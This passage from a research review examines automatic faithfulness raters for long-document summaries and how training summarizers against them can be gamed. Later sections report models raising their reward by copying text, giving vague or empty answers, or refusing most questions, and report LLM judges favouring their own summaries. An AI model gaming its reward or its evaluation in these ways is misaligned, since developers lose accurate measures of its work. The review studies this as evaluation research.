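| GPT-4 Turbo | Five retrieved passages | 41 | 219 | 16% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The whole book | 28 | 48 | 37% | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 41 | 31 | 57% | 0.58 |

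Claude 3 Opus had the best F1 on both labels, 0.96 on faithful claims and 0.58 on unfaithful ones. The 0.96 is only slightly better than the 0.95 that a program would have scored by calling every claim faithful. Claude missed 28 of the 69 unfaithful claims, and more than 40% of the claims it flagged as unfaithful were faithful.

However, the rater flagged 72 claims in total, close to the readers' 69. It judged 90.0% of the claims faithful, and the readers judged 90.5% faithful. These averages were close because the rater's missed errors and false alarms nearly cancelled out, so a developer who compared only the averages would think the rater was almost perfect.

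With retrieved passages, GPT-4 Turbo caught as many errors as Claude but rejected a third of the faithful claims. Its F1 of 0.25 is not far above the 0.17 from flagging every claim.

The sample is small, so Claude's detection rate of 59% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 71%. The true uncertainty is larger because the claims come from only seven books, and claims about the same book are not independent. Scores for individual summarizers are even less reliable. All the raters that used retrieved passages or the whole book scored 0 on unfaithful claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries, but those summaries contained very few such claims. Noise in the readers' labels may also explain some of the raters' apparent mistakes.

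### Why they failed

GPT-4 Turbo made many errors even when it did not have to search for the right passage. Given only the quotations that readers had chosen as evidence, it rejected 315 of the 654 faithful claims. The quotations were often short and hard to interpret without the context the readers had, such as who was speaking and what had happened before.

GPT-4 Turbo reported fewer errors when it had the whole book instead of five passages. Its false alarms fell from 219 to 48, but it also caught 13 fewer real errors.

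Detecting many of the errors requires inference. According to one summary, a character named Roman Kitt was under pressure from his father to join the family business. The reader rejected this claim because the father bribes people so that Roman can have his dream job. The book probably never states that Roman is free of pressure, so a rater has to infer this from the father's behavior.

Other claims depend on the structure of the whole book. One summary described a narrative as non-linear, with flashbacks and switches between alternate worlds, but the reader found it largely linear. A rater that finds two or three flashbacks could easily accept the claim, although checking it requires knowing how much of the book they take up.

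Kim and colleagues found that about 23% of Claude 3 Opus's mistakes involved non-narrative information, 21% common-sense reasoning and 13% confusion between characters. The poor results surprised them, because splitting a text into claims and checking each one had worked well elsewhere, including for machine-written biographies. One sentence is usually enough to settle a claim about someone's birthplace, but many claims about novels need much more text.

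### Tracing claims through intermediate summaries

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail, which traces a claim back through a model's intermediate summaries, on their FABLES+ dataset. The dataset contains 734 claims from new summaries of 22 of the books in Kim and colleagues' study. VeriTrail rejects a claim early after a set number of negative verdicts in a row, *q*.

| Rater | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision on unfaithful claims | Macro-F1 |
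|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 86.5% | 17.2% | 44.1% | 74.0 |
| VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 70.8% | 3.6% | 75.6% | 84.5 |
| Retrieval, 15 chunks | 69.8% | 16.7% | 39.6% | 69.6 |
| MiniCheck | 60.4% | 22.3% | 29.9% | 62.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole book | 31.2% | 9.7% | 33.7% | 61.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole book | 17.7% | 1.3% | 68.0% | 60.7 |

These percentages fit a test with 96 unfaithful and 610 faithful claims, after the researchers excluded the 4% of claims that at least one method had called inconclusive. At *q* = 3, VeriTrail caught 68 of the 96 errors and wrongly flagged 22 faithful claims. GPT-4.1 Mini caught only 17 errors because it accepted almost every claim. Gemini flagged 89 claims, close to the true number of errors, but only 30 of those claims were unfaithful.

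The comparison between VeriTrail and retrieval is the fairest one, because both used GPT-4o and the same instructions for reaching a verdict. At *q* = 3, VeriTrail caught 68 errors and raised 22 false alarms, while retrieval caught 67 errors and raised 102 false alarms. VeriTrail's advantage was therefore in confirming true claims. Retrieval checks each claim against one set of passages, and if these leave out part of the evidence, a true claim looks unsupported. VeriTrail widens its search of the text after a negative verdict.

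This second look, added by raising *q* from 1 to 3, removed 83 of 105 false alarms, but it also led VeriTrail to accept 15 errors it had caught at first. Someone who needs to find as many errors as possible might prefer *q* = 1, even though more than half of its flags are wrong.

VeriTrail's lead over whole-book prompting is harder to explain. One likely reason is that VeriTrail selects the evidence and judges the claim in separate steps, while a model given the whole book has to search more than 100,000 tokens and reach a verdict in one step.

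But some of the gap may come from the models rather than the design, because Metropolitansky and Larson tested whole-book prompting with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, not GPT-4o. The instructions also mattered, since GPT-4.1 Mini did better on the novels with Kim and colleagues' shorter prompt than with the one used for the table.

Kim and colleagues had found the opposite, with whole-book prompting well ahead of retrieval. But their retrieval system gave the model far less text than Metropolitansky and Larson's did, so the two studies don't show which method is better in general.

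FABLES+ is also easier in one respect, because 48% of its claims restate information that readers had already accepted in the earlier study. The researchers labeled these claims faithful without checking them again. FABLES+ is harder in another respect, because it counts partly supported claims as errors, whereas Kim and colleagues left them out. The difference between a detection rate of 71% on one dataset and 59% on the other therefore doesn't measure progress between the two studies.

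On the collection of news articles, Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected 55% of the faithful claims, compared with about 10% on novels. VeriTrail caught 56% of the errors in the news answers at *q* = 3 and 90% at *q* = 1. A developer who chose *q* = 3 because of its results on novels would have missed far more errors on news than with *q* = 1.

### Training raters on pairs of claims

Training might make a small model a better rater, but it requires thousands of labeled claims about books. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) generated 19,000 such claims from 479 public-domain novels averaging about 90,000 tokens.

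Language models first condensed each book into chapter outlines and a short summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used these to write pairs of claims, one true and one false, that differ in a detail. In one pair, the crew in one claim explores a planet's surface in a jet boat without landing, while in the other they land their spaceship to explore it. Each claim cost about five cents, compared with $1.70 for a claim written by someone who had read the book.

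A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. Random guessing scores 25% and labeling every claim true scores 0%, so a model can't get a high score by accepting nearly everything, as GPT-4.1 Mini did on FABLES+. But half of the claims are false, a far higher share than in most real summaries, so the score doesn't show how often a rater would be right when it flags a claim in practice.

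Training on these claims raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from 27.9% to 76.0% on pairs from books it had not trained on, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 51.0% to 73.9%. If a model is equally accurate on true and false claims and its mistakes are independent, a score of 76% means it labels about 87% of individual claims correctly.

The gains were much smaller on NoCha, a benchmark of 1,001 pairs that people wrote about recent novels. Llama's score rose from 16.5% to 32.2% and Qwen's from 24.1% to 32.4%, so after training both were only a little better than guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model on NoCha when Pham and colleagues wrote their paper, scored 67.4%.

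Pham and colleagues suggest that people write about small details that don't appear in a model's outline. One NoCha pair about Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup* concerns whether a character can work out what type of portal a "reagents key" opens. She can't, because the object is a cure for poisoning. An outline with five to seven major events per chapter could easily omit that detail.

The trained Qwen model also made more errors on false claims than on true ones. In one part of the test, it accepted 97 false claims and rejected 37 true ones. It most often accepted false claims that changed an event or swapped characters. A rater with this weakness would tend to overstate how faithful summaries are.

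Training on claims about single chapters worked slightly better than training on claims that combine several chapters, even for judging multi-chapter claims. Pham and colleagues think the multi-chapter claims may be too hard for models of this size to learn from. The generated labels also contain mistakes. The researchers checked 66 claims by hand and found about 9% invalid, for example because a claim labeled false was arguably true.

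### Agreement of over 90%, but about what?

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, reported that their rater agreed with experts more than 90% of the time. Their program, HAMLET, divides 16 recent novels into excerpts of about 4,000 tokens and generates questions about each excerpt. A summarizer receives the whole book and answers a question with a short summary. GPT-4o then checks every sentence of the summary, but only against the excerpt the question came from.

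GPT-4o's faithfulness labels matched the experts' labels 91.6% of the time on 600 summary sentences. The experts were three graduate students in language processing, who discussed their disagreements until they agreed on one label for each item.

| Rater | What it read | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Excerpt | 91.6% |
| Crowdworkers, majority of three | Excerpt | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Excerpt | 64.3% |
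| GPT-4o with an earlier method, FineSurE | Whole book | 52.9% |

GPT-4o was clearly good at comparing a sentence with a few pages of text, and its agreement with the experts didn't come just from accepting everything. HAMLET rated only 55% to 58% of all summary sentences faithful, so if the sample was similar, a program that always answered "faithful" would have agreed with the experts a little over half the time.

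A sentence can be faithful to the book without support in the excerpt. Suppose a question concerns a quarrel in chapter 12, and the summary correctly adds that the two characters met at school, which only chapter 3 mentions. A rater with only the excerpt would mark that sentence unfaithful. Deng and colleagues describe the experts' task as checking each sentence against the source document, but the experts were three students, who probably did not read all 16 novels. If they also judged from the excerpt, they would have made the same mistake, and it would count as agreement with the rater.

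The errors fit this explanation. HAMLET classified 95% of them as information missing from the text, and its faithfulness scores are far lower than the 69% to 91% of claims that Kim and colleagues' readers accepted. Other causes are possible because the summarizers and tasks differed, but some of the information counted as missing may be in other chapters.

If so, the 52.9% in the last row doesn't show that GPT-4o failed when it had the whole book. Its agreement could have dropped because it correctly accepted sentences that the excerpt didn't support. HAMLET's result is good evidence that a rater can judge a claim once it has the right few pages, but it doesn't show whether a rater can check a summary against a whole book. Someone with a summary of a novel has no such question to help them find the right excerpt.

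### Results vary by kind of document

Nearly all of these tests use fiction, but *UniSumEval* compares raters across nine kinds of text. The table shows the Pearson correlation between three raters' faithfulness scores for whole summaries and the human scores (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The first two raters used GPT-4 Turbo, and the third, AlignScore, is a small entailment model. The last column shows how well the human annotators agreed with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

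| Kind of text | One score per summary | Sentence by sentence | AlignScore | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle (short) | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Daily conversation (short) | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| News (short) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Booking conversation (short) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Meetings (long) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Interviews (long) | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
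| Government reports (long) | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Science fiction (long) | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Medical literature (long) | −0.14 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

"Long" here means an average of 900 words or more, so most of these texts are much shorter than a book. Even so, the average correlation fell from 0.67 on short texts to 0.35 on long ones for the rater that gave each summary a single score. For the rater that scored each sentence, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.49. On medical literature, the single score was useless, but the sentence-level rater did about as well as on the other texts.

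Rating even smaller units did not help. FActScore, which splits a summary into individual facts and checks each one, had correlations between −0.13 and 0.10 in every domain. The researchers blamed the splitting, which often produced overlapping or incorrect facts. GPT-4 had split Kim and colleagues' book summaries accurately, so the problem may be how FActScore splits text rather than claim-level checking itself.

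Annotators also agreed less about most of the long texts. No rater can closely match noisy labels, so some of the decline between the top and bottom of the table probably comes from the labels. The labels may also be biased toward raters based on language models, because the annotators saw a language model's verdict while they worked.

AlignScore's low correlations are a reason for caution in medical work, where researchers still use small entailment models. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a model of this kind scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials written for three audiences. It compared each sentence with the trial record and counted the sentence as faithful if the estimated probability of entailment exceeded 0.5. This method is cheap, but a plain-language sentence can be faithful while looking very different from the technical record. A hospital would want to see how often clinicians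 agreed with such scores before relying on them to compare summaries for patients and doctors.

Some clinical research also uses prompted language models instead of human checkers. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) describes a competition to write medical notes from recorded consultations of about nine minutes each. The organizers used Google's Gemma 4 31B to split each note into claims and check them against the transcript. It marked 0.08% of the winning system's claims as hallucinated and 0.16% as contradicted, or about one claim in 400 in total.

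The evaluation that Olev and Alumäe report includes no clinicians' labels, so the judge's detection rate is unknown. The very low error rate would be an excellent result if the judge caught most errors, but it could also mean that the judge overlooked them.

The competition had one check on the judge, a separate measure that matched medical terms in the notes with those in reference notes. The judge's faithfulness scores ranked the 21 entries in almost the same order as this measure did (a rank correlation of 0.91). However, a language model had also written the reference notes, and Olev and Alumäe point out that both measures ultimately depend on language models. They also point out that agreement may be weaker on individual notes, and a doctor who signs a note needs to know whether that particular note is faithful.

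The consultations in the main test were also synthetic and short. A discharge summary may draw on years of records, where the checker has to search for evidence and may find conflicting notes. Good results on nine-minute conversations therefore don't show that a rater can check a summary of a full patient record.

### Tests of newer models

Searches in late 2026 found no published results for 2026 models on Kim and colleagues' claims or on FABLES+. The detection rates of 59% and 71% come from 2024 models, so current models may detect more errors. The available tests of newer models measure related skills.

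In *VELC-Bench* (2026), Cem Dilmegani of the consultancy AIMultiple tested whether models could check financial figures in very long inputs. Half of the 100 claims gave a company's correct figure, such as its quarterly revenue, and half gave one that was 8% to 25% too high or too low. Claude Fable 5 confirmed 90% of the correct claims and rejected 94% of the false ones. It received the 850,000 tokens as a file and used search tools to find what it needed instead of reading all of it.

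This detection rate is much higher than any in the tests on novels, even though the input was much longer. But the task was much easier, because every false claim contradicted a specific figure that a search could find. The model never had to establish that something was missing from the source or draw a conclusion from scattered scenes. With 50 false claims, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%.

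If only 2 claims in 100 were unfaithful, fewer than one flag in six would be correct, even from a rater that catches 94% of errors and wrongly flags only 10% of faithful claims. When checking good summaries, lowering that false-alarm rate to 2% would help far more than catching the remaining 6% of errors.

Artificial errors are also easier to detect than errors that models make on their own. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors on several benchmarks of text that should be based on supplied documents. On HaluEval, where the errors are artificial, every detector had an F1 above 0.8, and one reached 0.996. Scores were considerably lower on benchmarks with natural errors. On one of these, F1 fell by another 0.09 to 0.23 when the source text exceeded 5,000 characters (only about 800 words). A high score on altered figures or planted contradictions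 may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector works on real summaries.

For fiction, the most relevant recent results come from *LongNovel*, where DeepSeek-v4-flash reached a balanced accuracy of 83.0% on the longest texts. VeriTrail with GPT-4o reached 83.6% on FABLES+ at *q* = 3. The claims and texts differ, so these scores can't be used to rank the two, but they suggest that some newer models may reach similar accuracy without VeriTrail's elaborate procedure. It would be risky to assume that every new model can, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16 points lower than DeepSeek.

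Some recent raters are open-weight models rather than large commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues had an annotator label 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the models' labels. Labels from Qwen3-32B, the most accurate open-weight model they tested, differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark. Those from Llama-3.1-8B differed on as many as 29%. Whether these rates are good depends on how rare the errors were.

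Newer automatic raters can agree closely with people when scores are averaged over many summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi. Human raters and a language-model judge both found statistically significant differences in faithfulness for all five models. On coherence, which is supposedly easier to judge, they agreed on whether there was a significant difference for only one model. Because these results rest on average scores, the judge could match people's conclusions about faithfulness while flagging quite different sentences.

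The missing test would be fairly cheap to run. Kim and colleagues have published their summaries and labels, and processing the seven books for all 723 claims would cost about $21 using Claude Fable 5.2 with caching, plus the cost of the model's output and copies of the books. Newer models may have trained on those labels, though. A poor score would still be informative, but confirming a very good one would require paying people to label claims about new books.

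## Using an automatic rater to compare and train models

A rater that misses many errors may still rank summarizers well enough if it misses about the same share of errors in each one's summaries. Premise 5 depends on this consistency. The premise is that a rater's verdicts stay close to the human standard when the summarizer changes or when developers train the summarizer against the rater.

### How the measured error rate depends on the true one

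A rater flags some of the unfaithful claims and some of the faithful ones, so the error rate it reports is:

measured error rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The table applies this formula to two raters that Metropolitansky and Larson tested on FABLES+: VeriTrail at *q* = 3 (70.8% detection, 3.6% false alarms) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (31.2% and 9.7%). It shows results for the true error rate in FABLES+, about 14%, and for a hypothetical rate of 2%, which would require a much better summarizer.

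| True error rate | VeriTrail reports | Gemini 1.5 Pro reports |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.14 × 0.708 + 0.86 × 0.036 = 13.0% | 0.14 × 0.312 + 0.86 × 0.097 = 12.7% |
| 2% | 0.02 × 0.708 + 0.98 × 0.036 = 4.9% | 0.02 × 0.312 + 0.98 × 0.097 = 10.1% |

When the true error rate is 14%, both raters' estimates are about right, though Gemini's is only because its false alarms happen to offset the errors it misses. When the true rate falls to 2%, VeriTrail's estimate drops by 62% and Gemini's by only 20%. A developer who relied on Gemini would conclude that the improvements had helped little.

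Each rater's average is exactly right only at the true error rate where its missed errors and false alarms cancel out, which is 11.0% for VeriTrail and 12.4% for Gemini. A rater's average may therefore match the human average on one set of summaries but be badly wrong on a set with fewer or more errors.

A developer can partly make up for an insensitive rater by checking more claims. If errors are independent, telling a true error rate of 14% from one of 10% takes about 1,030 claims per model with perfect labels, 2,230 with VeriTrail and 22,800 with Gemini. At $1.20 per claim, VeriTrail with GPT-4o would cost about $2,700 per model. Readers who already knew the books would cost about $1,700 at $1.65 per claim, if their labels were perfect. VeriTrail would cost more overall despite its lower price per claim because it needs more claims, although today's cheaper models would favor the automatic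 rater.

### When a rater ranks summarizers correctly

If a rater has the same detection and false-alarm rates for two summarizers, the measured difference between them is:

measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The rater then understates the gap but, given enough claims, ranks the summarizers correctly if its detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate. This helps explain why raters often do better on averages than on individual summaries. In tests by Song and colleagues, the best rater's scores correlated with human scores at 0.65 for individual summaries and 0.98 for summarizers' averages. However, those scores combined faithfulness with completeness and conciseness, and covered only nine summarizers.

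An automatic rater can reverse the ranking of two models if it catches a larger share of one model's errors than of the other's. Suppose model A mostly misjudges characters' motives, while model B mostly gets names and dates wrong. The rater catches wrong names and dates more easily, so it may rank A above B even if A makes more errors.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 8% |
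| Detection rate | 40% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 3% |
| Measured error rate | 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 6.7% | 0.08 × 0.70 + 0.92 × 0.03 = 8.4% |

Model B is more faithful, but the rater ranks model A first. Checking more summaries would only make this wrong ranking look more certain. A difference in the rater's false alarm rate between models can also produce a wrong ranking. When at least 90% of claims are faithful, each extra percentage point in the false alarm rate adds at least 0.9 points to the measured error rate.

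### Evidence that the rates change

A test of a metric on one generation of summarizers may not apply to the next. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a reference summary, with people's preferences between summaries. ROUGE agreed with people about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained on human feedback. People were judging overall quality rather than faithfulness.

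A rater's accuracy can also depend on where the evidence appears in its prompt. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, collected eight datasets of summaries that people had labeled for faithfulness. For five of the datasets, they moved the source documents or sections most similar to the summary to the beginning, middle or end of GPT-4o's prompt. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy changed by 2.4 to 7.8 points, depending on the dataset. On chemistry papers, it fell from 63.4% to 57.4% when the most similar sections were in the middle.

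The 7.8-point change comes from only 90 news summaries, so some of it may be chance. But those news articles were already in random order, so rearranging them should have made no difference. If one summarizer draws more on the middle of a document than another, a rater with this weakness could have different detection rates for the two.

Wan and colleagues recommend checking each summary sentence against each document separately and keeping the highest score, so that the order of the documents can't affect the result. Across the eight datasets, this method was almost as accurate as giving GPT-4o all the documents at once (63.3% against 64.1%). However, it can wrongly reject a sentence that needs evidence from two documents.

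Switching raters can change the measured error rate even more. In *Real-World Summarization*, two groups of crowdworkers marked 320 and 315 errors in the same hotel highlights. GPT-4o marked 556, often for nonsensical reasons. Gemma 3 marked 178, and o3-mini marked very few, though those were accurate. The models marked more errors when the researchers told them to be more lenient and showed them a correct highlight. The crowdworkers' labels were poor too, so their totals aren't a reliable count of the actual errors.

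Two strong models can disagree just as badly. In *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization* (Sumit, Roy and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 1,000 summaries of Bangla news articles. GPT-5.2 reported no hallucinations, while Claude reported them in 25.5% of the summaries.

Five of the researchers then reviewed 200 of the summaries blind. Where the judges had disagreed, the reviewers agreed with Claude in 84% of cases and with GPT-5.2 in 38%. These add up to more than 100%, presumably because a reviewer could find both judgments acceptable. A judge that detects no errors gives a summarizer the same score however many errors the summarizer makes. The paper also averages the two judges' hallucination rates to get 12.8%, but averaging the rate from a judge that flags nothing with the rate from one that flags a quarter of the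 summaries doesn't produce a better estimate.

### Do language models favor their own summaries?

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested whether automatic raters favor model-written summaries. Five models each rated summaries by all five models and by human writers on a five-point scale, without seeing who had written them. The main results exclude each model's ratings of its own summaries. The models rated the human summaries as more faithful than every model's, by 0.34 to 0.53 points on average, and human raters also preferred the human summaries on faithfulness. This is good evidence against a general bias toward model-written text, at least when the models rate faithfulness separately from style.

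Including the models' ratings of their own summaries narrowed the human lead in faithfulness for all five models but never reversed it. Adding Claude's ratings of its own summaries to those of the other four judges cut the human lead over Claude from 0.49 to 0.26 points. This implies that Claude rated its own summaries about 0.66 points above the human ones (5 × 0.26 − 4 × 0.49 = −0.66). By the same calculation, GPT, Gemini and Qwen also rated their own summaries above the human ones, but Kimi did not. Researchers who use one model as both the summarizer and the only judge could therefore get the ranking backward.

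The ranking also depends on what counts as an error. When the researchers used a strict definition of faithfulness and checked claims against the source alone, human summaries scored higher on four of the five datasets. The models scored higher on science news, averaging 0.74 to the human writers' 0.69, because the writers had added accurate background that the research papers didn't contain.

Coarse scores can also bias an automatic rater against older, smaller models. Song and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to pick out good summaries from those written by 13 models. Only 5% of its picks came from older, smaller models such as BART when it gave each summary a single score for each quality being rated. That share rose to 19% when it judged individual sentences and key facts, a method that matched human scores better.

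Labels that give no information about the text may also influence judges. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed judges pairs of summaries with correct source labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges. The judges' rankings and explanations shifted even though the summaries stayed the same. A comparison should therefore hide from the judge which model wrote each summary.

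### Training a summarizer against a rater

A developer can train a summarizer against a rater by turning the rater's labels into a reward, such as the share of sentences the rater accepts. In reinforcement learning, the summarizer writes summaries, the rater scores them, and training makes the summarizer more likely to produce text like the high-scoring summaries. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the summarizer learns from a fixed set of summary pairs in which one summary scored higher than the other.

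The summarizer can raise its score by making fewer errors, as intended, but also by shifting toward errors that the rater misses or toward a style that the rater rarely flags by mistake. Suppose the true error rate stays at 14%, but the summarizer's errors change until VeriTrail detects only 30% of them. The measured rate falls from 13.0% to 7.3%, even though the summaries are no more faithful. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including text with errors the rater misses.

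Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They used an entailment model as the rater and penalized the model for drifting too far from the original summarizer. They then asked people to check the results.

| | Before training | After training |
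|---|---|---|
| Summaries the rater accepted | 64% | 95% |
| Human judgments that the article supported the summary | 27% | 57% |

The improvement was real, since the share of positive human judgments rose by almost as many points as the rater's. But after training, the rater flagged only 5% of summaries, while 43% of human judgments were negative, so more training on the same reward could do little to fix the remaining errors.

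People checked 100 summaries from the trained model and rejected 39 by majority vote. In 28 of these, the problem was a small addition, such as a name, a number or a job title that the article didn't mention. The automatic rater had accepted most of them. Roit and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fix errors that the rater can't detect.

Training a summarizer on a weak rater's ratings can make it less faithful. Song and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on several sets of automatic ratings, then had crowdworkers check the new summaries. Before this training, 90.2% of the summary sentences were faithful. Training on ratings from the 8B model lowered this to 86.8%, while ratings from the 70B version with the same scoring method raised it to 94.7%. More detailed ratings from the 70B model, covering faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, raised it to 98.0%. Each figure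 comes from only 70 summaries, and the crowdworkers may have missed errors, but the results suggest that training on a good rater's ratings can make summaries more faithful.

### Vague, copied and empty text

Training can also teach a summarizer to leave out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the rater's verdict changed during training, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them, the summarizer had dropped a detail such as a time or place. In 13, it had replaced something specific with something broader. For example, it first wrote that two astronauts had landed in Florida, and later that they had returned to Earth.

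This isn't always a loss, since people also rated the trained model's summaries as more concise and better at covering the important points. But when the researchers trained a much smaller model, its summaries shrank to half the length of the reference summaries.

Copying the source is another easy way to score well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes summarizers that copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Their reward came from human preferences, so this problem isn't unique to automatic raters. The labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but not copying.

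Copied sentences are usually faithful, but *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) examines summaries that mislead readers even though every sentence comes from the source. For example, a summary of the bridge inquiry might copy "He warned the council in March" from a passage about a contractor and place it after a sentence about the chief engineer, so readers would think the engineer gave the warning.

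In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to block these shortcuts one at a time. They trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, a task close to summarization, and rewarded them for the share of sentences that a checker found supported. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. An "empty" sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

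| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 39% | 74 | 22% | 6% |
| Reward alone | 99% | 73% | 14 | 18% | 0% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92% | 39% | 60 | 29% | 15% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92% | 12% | 37 | 67% | 65% |
| DPO | 95% | 53% | 56 | 17% | 2% |

When trained with the reward alone, the model got a nearly perfect score by giving very short answers, mostly copied from the passages. Its score for containing the expected answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Adding a penalty for copying stopped the copying, but the model then refused to answer almost two-thirds of the questions.

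Pham, Vu and colleagues got better results by rewarding a sentence only if the passages support it, the model mostly wrote it in its own words, and it adds something to the question. Their method also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence can't benefit from a good one next to it. Across four models and five datasets, the share of unsupported sentences among those the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, according to a judge that wasn't used in training. The answers also contained more supported sentences. However, the test for copying only detects matching strings of words, so the method still rewards close paraphrases.

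None of these experiments trained a model to summarize whole books. The risk may be greater for books, because raters built on 2024 models missed many of the errors in book summaries, and training could reinforce the errors they miss.

### Several judges, held-out raters and human checks

Using several judges is cheap and exposes some failures. In the Bangla study by Sumit and colleagues, human reviewers checked cases where both judges had agreed and confirmed the verdict in 93% of them. A developer could therefore have reviewers spend most of their time on cases where the judges disagree. Reviewers should still check some summaries that every judge accepted, since judges can miss the same errors.

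Another safeguard is a held-out rater, which the developer uses for evaluation but never for training, so the summarizer can't have adapted to its weaknesses. In the BBC experiment, the training rater's score rose from 64% to 95%, while a second automatic measure, based on questions and answers, rose only from 41% to 55%.

Held-out raters can also overestimate progress. For one of the models that Pham, Vu and colleagues trained with their new method, the share of unsupported sentences on one dataset fell from 27.9% to 17.4% as measured by the held-out judge, a reduction of 38%. Human annotators found a smaller reduction of 25%, from 33.2% to 24.8%, on 250 questions from the same dataset. Chance may explain part of the difference.

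A held-out faithfulness rater is also likely to accept copied and empty sentences, because the source usually supports them, so developers have to track copying, length, refusals and completeness separately. Judges that compare whole answers can help. All three standard ways of training on the reward raised it, but neither of two such judges, from different model families, preferred any of the resulting models to the original.

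Human checks need repeating because the summarizer keeps changing. According to Roit and colleagues, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* repeatedly collected human comparisons of summaries from its current model and retrained the reward model on them. Fairly small checks can be enough to reveal a serious failure. In the BBC experiment, 100 summaries with three human raters each were enough to show that an automatic rater's score of 95% corresponded to a human score of 57%.

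Labeling 20 book summaries at $40 each would cost $800 and provide about 480 labeled claims. If 5% of the claims are unfaithful, the sample contains about 24 errors. A detection rate of 70% would then have a margin of error of about 18 points. That is too imprecise to compare two good raters, but precise enough to notice a fall to 30%. The developer can also use the readers' labels to correct the rater's measured error rate.

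## Tests of whether a rater can replace human annotators

Researchers usually report how often an automatic rater agrees with human annotators, but no agreement rate by itself justifies replacing them. In two published tests, a rater passes if it does about as well as one more human annotator would. Both tests need several annotators for each claim, which almost no study of book summaries has. When errors are rare, the older test can also pass a program that calls every claim faithful.

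### Flagging claims, scoring summaries and ranking summarizers

People use raters to flag individual claims, to score a single summary and to rank summarizers. A rater can rank summarizers perfectly and still be poor at flagging claims. This can happen if, for example, it catches 30% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones, whichever model wrote the summary.

| Summarizer | True error rate | Measured error rate |
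|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 6.25% |
| B | 10% | 7.5% |
| C | 15% | 8.75% |
| D | 20% | 10% |
| E | 25% | 11.25% |

The two columns have a correlation of exactly 1, but the rater misses 70% of the errors. If each model made the same number of claims, about half of the rater's flags are wrong.

The rater is also bad at scoring individual summaries. Given two summaries of 24 claims each, one with two errors and the other with six, it raises more flags on the worse summary only about 60% of the time and more on the better one 21% of the time.

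To flag claims, a developer needs to know the rater's detection rate and false-alarm rate. To score individual summaries, they need to know how much the rater's score for a single summary differs from the readers' scores, and whether it differs more than the readers' scores differ from each other. To rank summarizers, they need evidence that the rater correctly orders models of similar quality, because even a poor rater can separate a model with 5% errors from one with 25%.

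### The Alternative Annotator Test

The test proposed by Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, requires at least three people who have labeled the same items. For claims with two possible labels, it works like this:

1. Leave out one annotator, *j*.
2. For each claim, count how many of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the rater, and how many gave the same label as *j*. Whoever matches more of them wins the claim. A tie counts as a win for both.
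3. Calculate *j*'s advantage, *d*: the share of claims that *j* wins minus the share that the rater wins.
4. Test whether *d* is significantly below a margin, ε, which allows for the rater's lower cost. With *n* claims and a standard deviation of *s* for the claim-by-claim differences, the test statistic is *t* = (*d* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*). A sufficiently negative *t* means that the rater beats *j*.
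5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Pass the rater if it beats at least half of the annotators.

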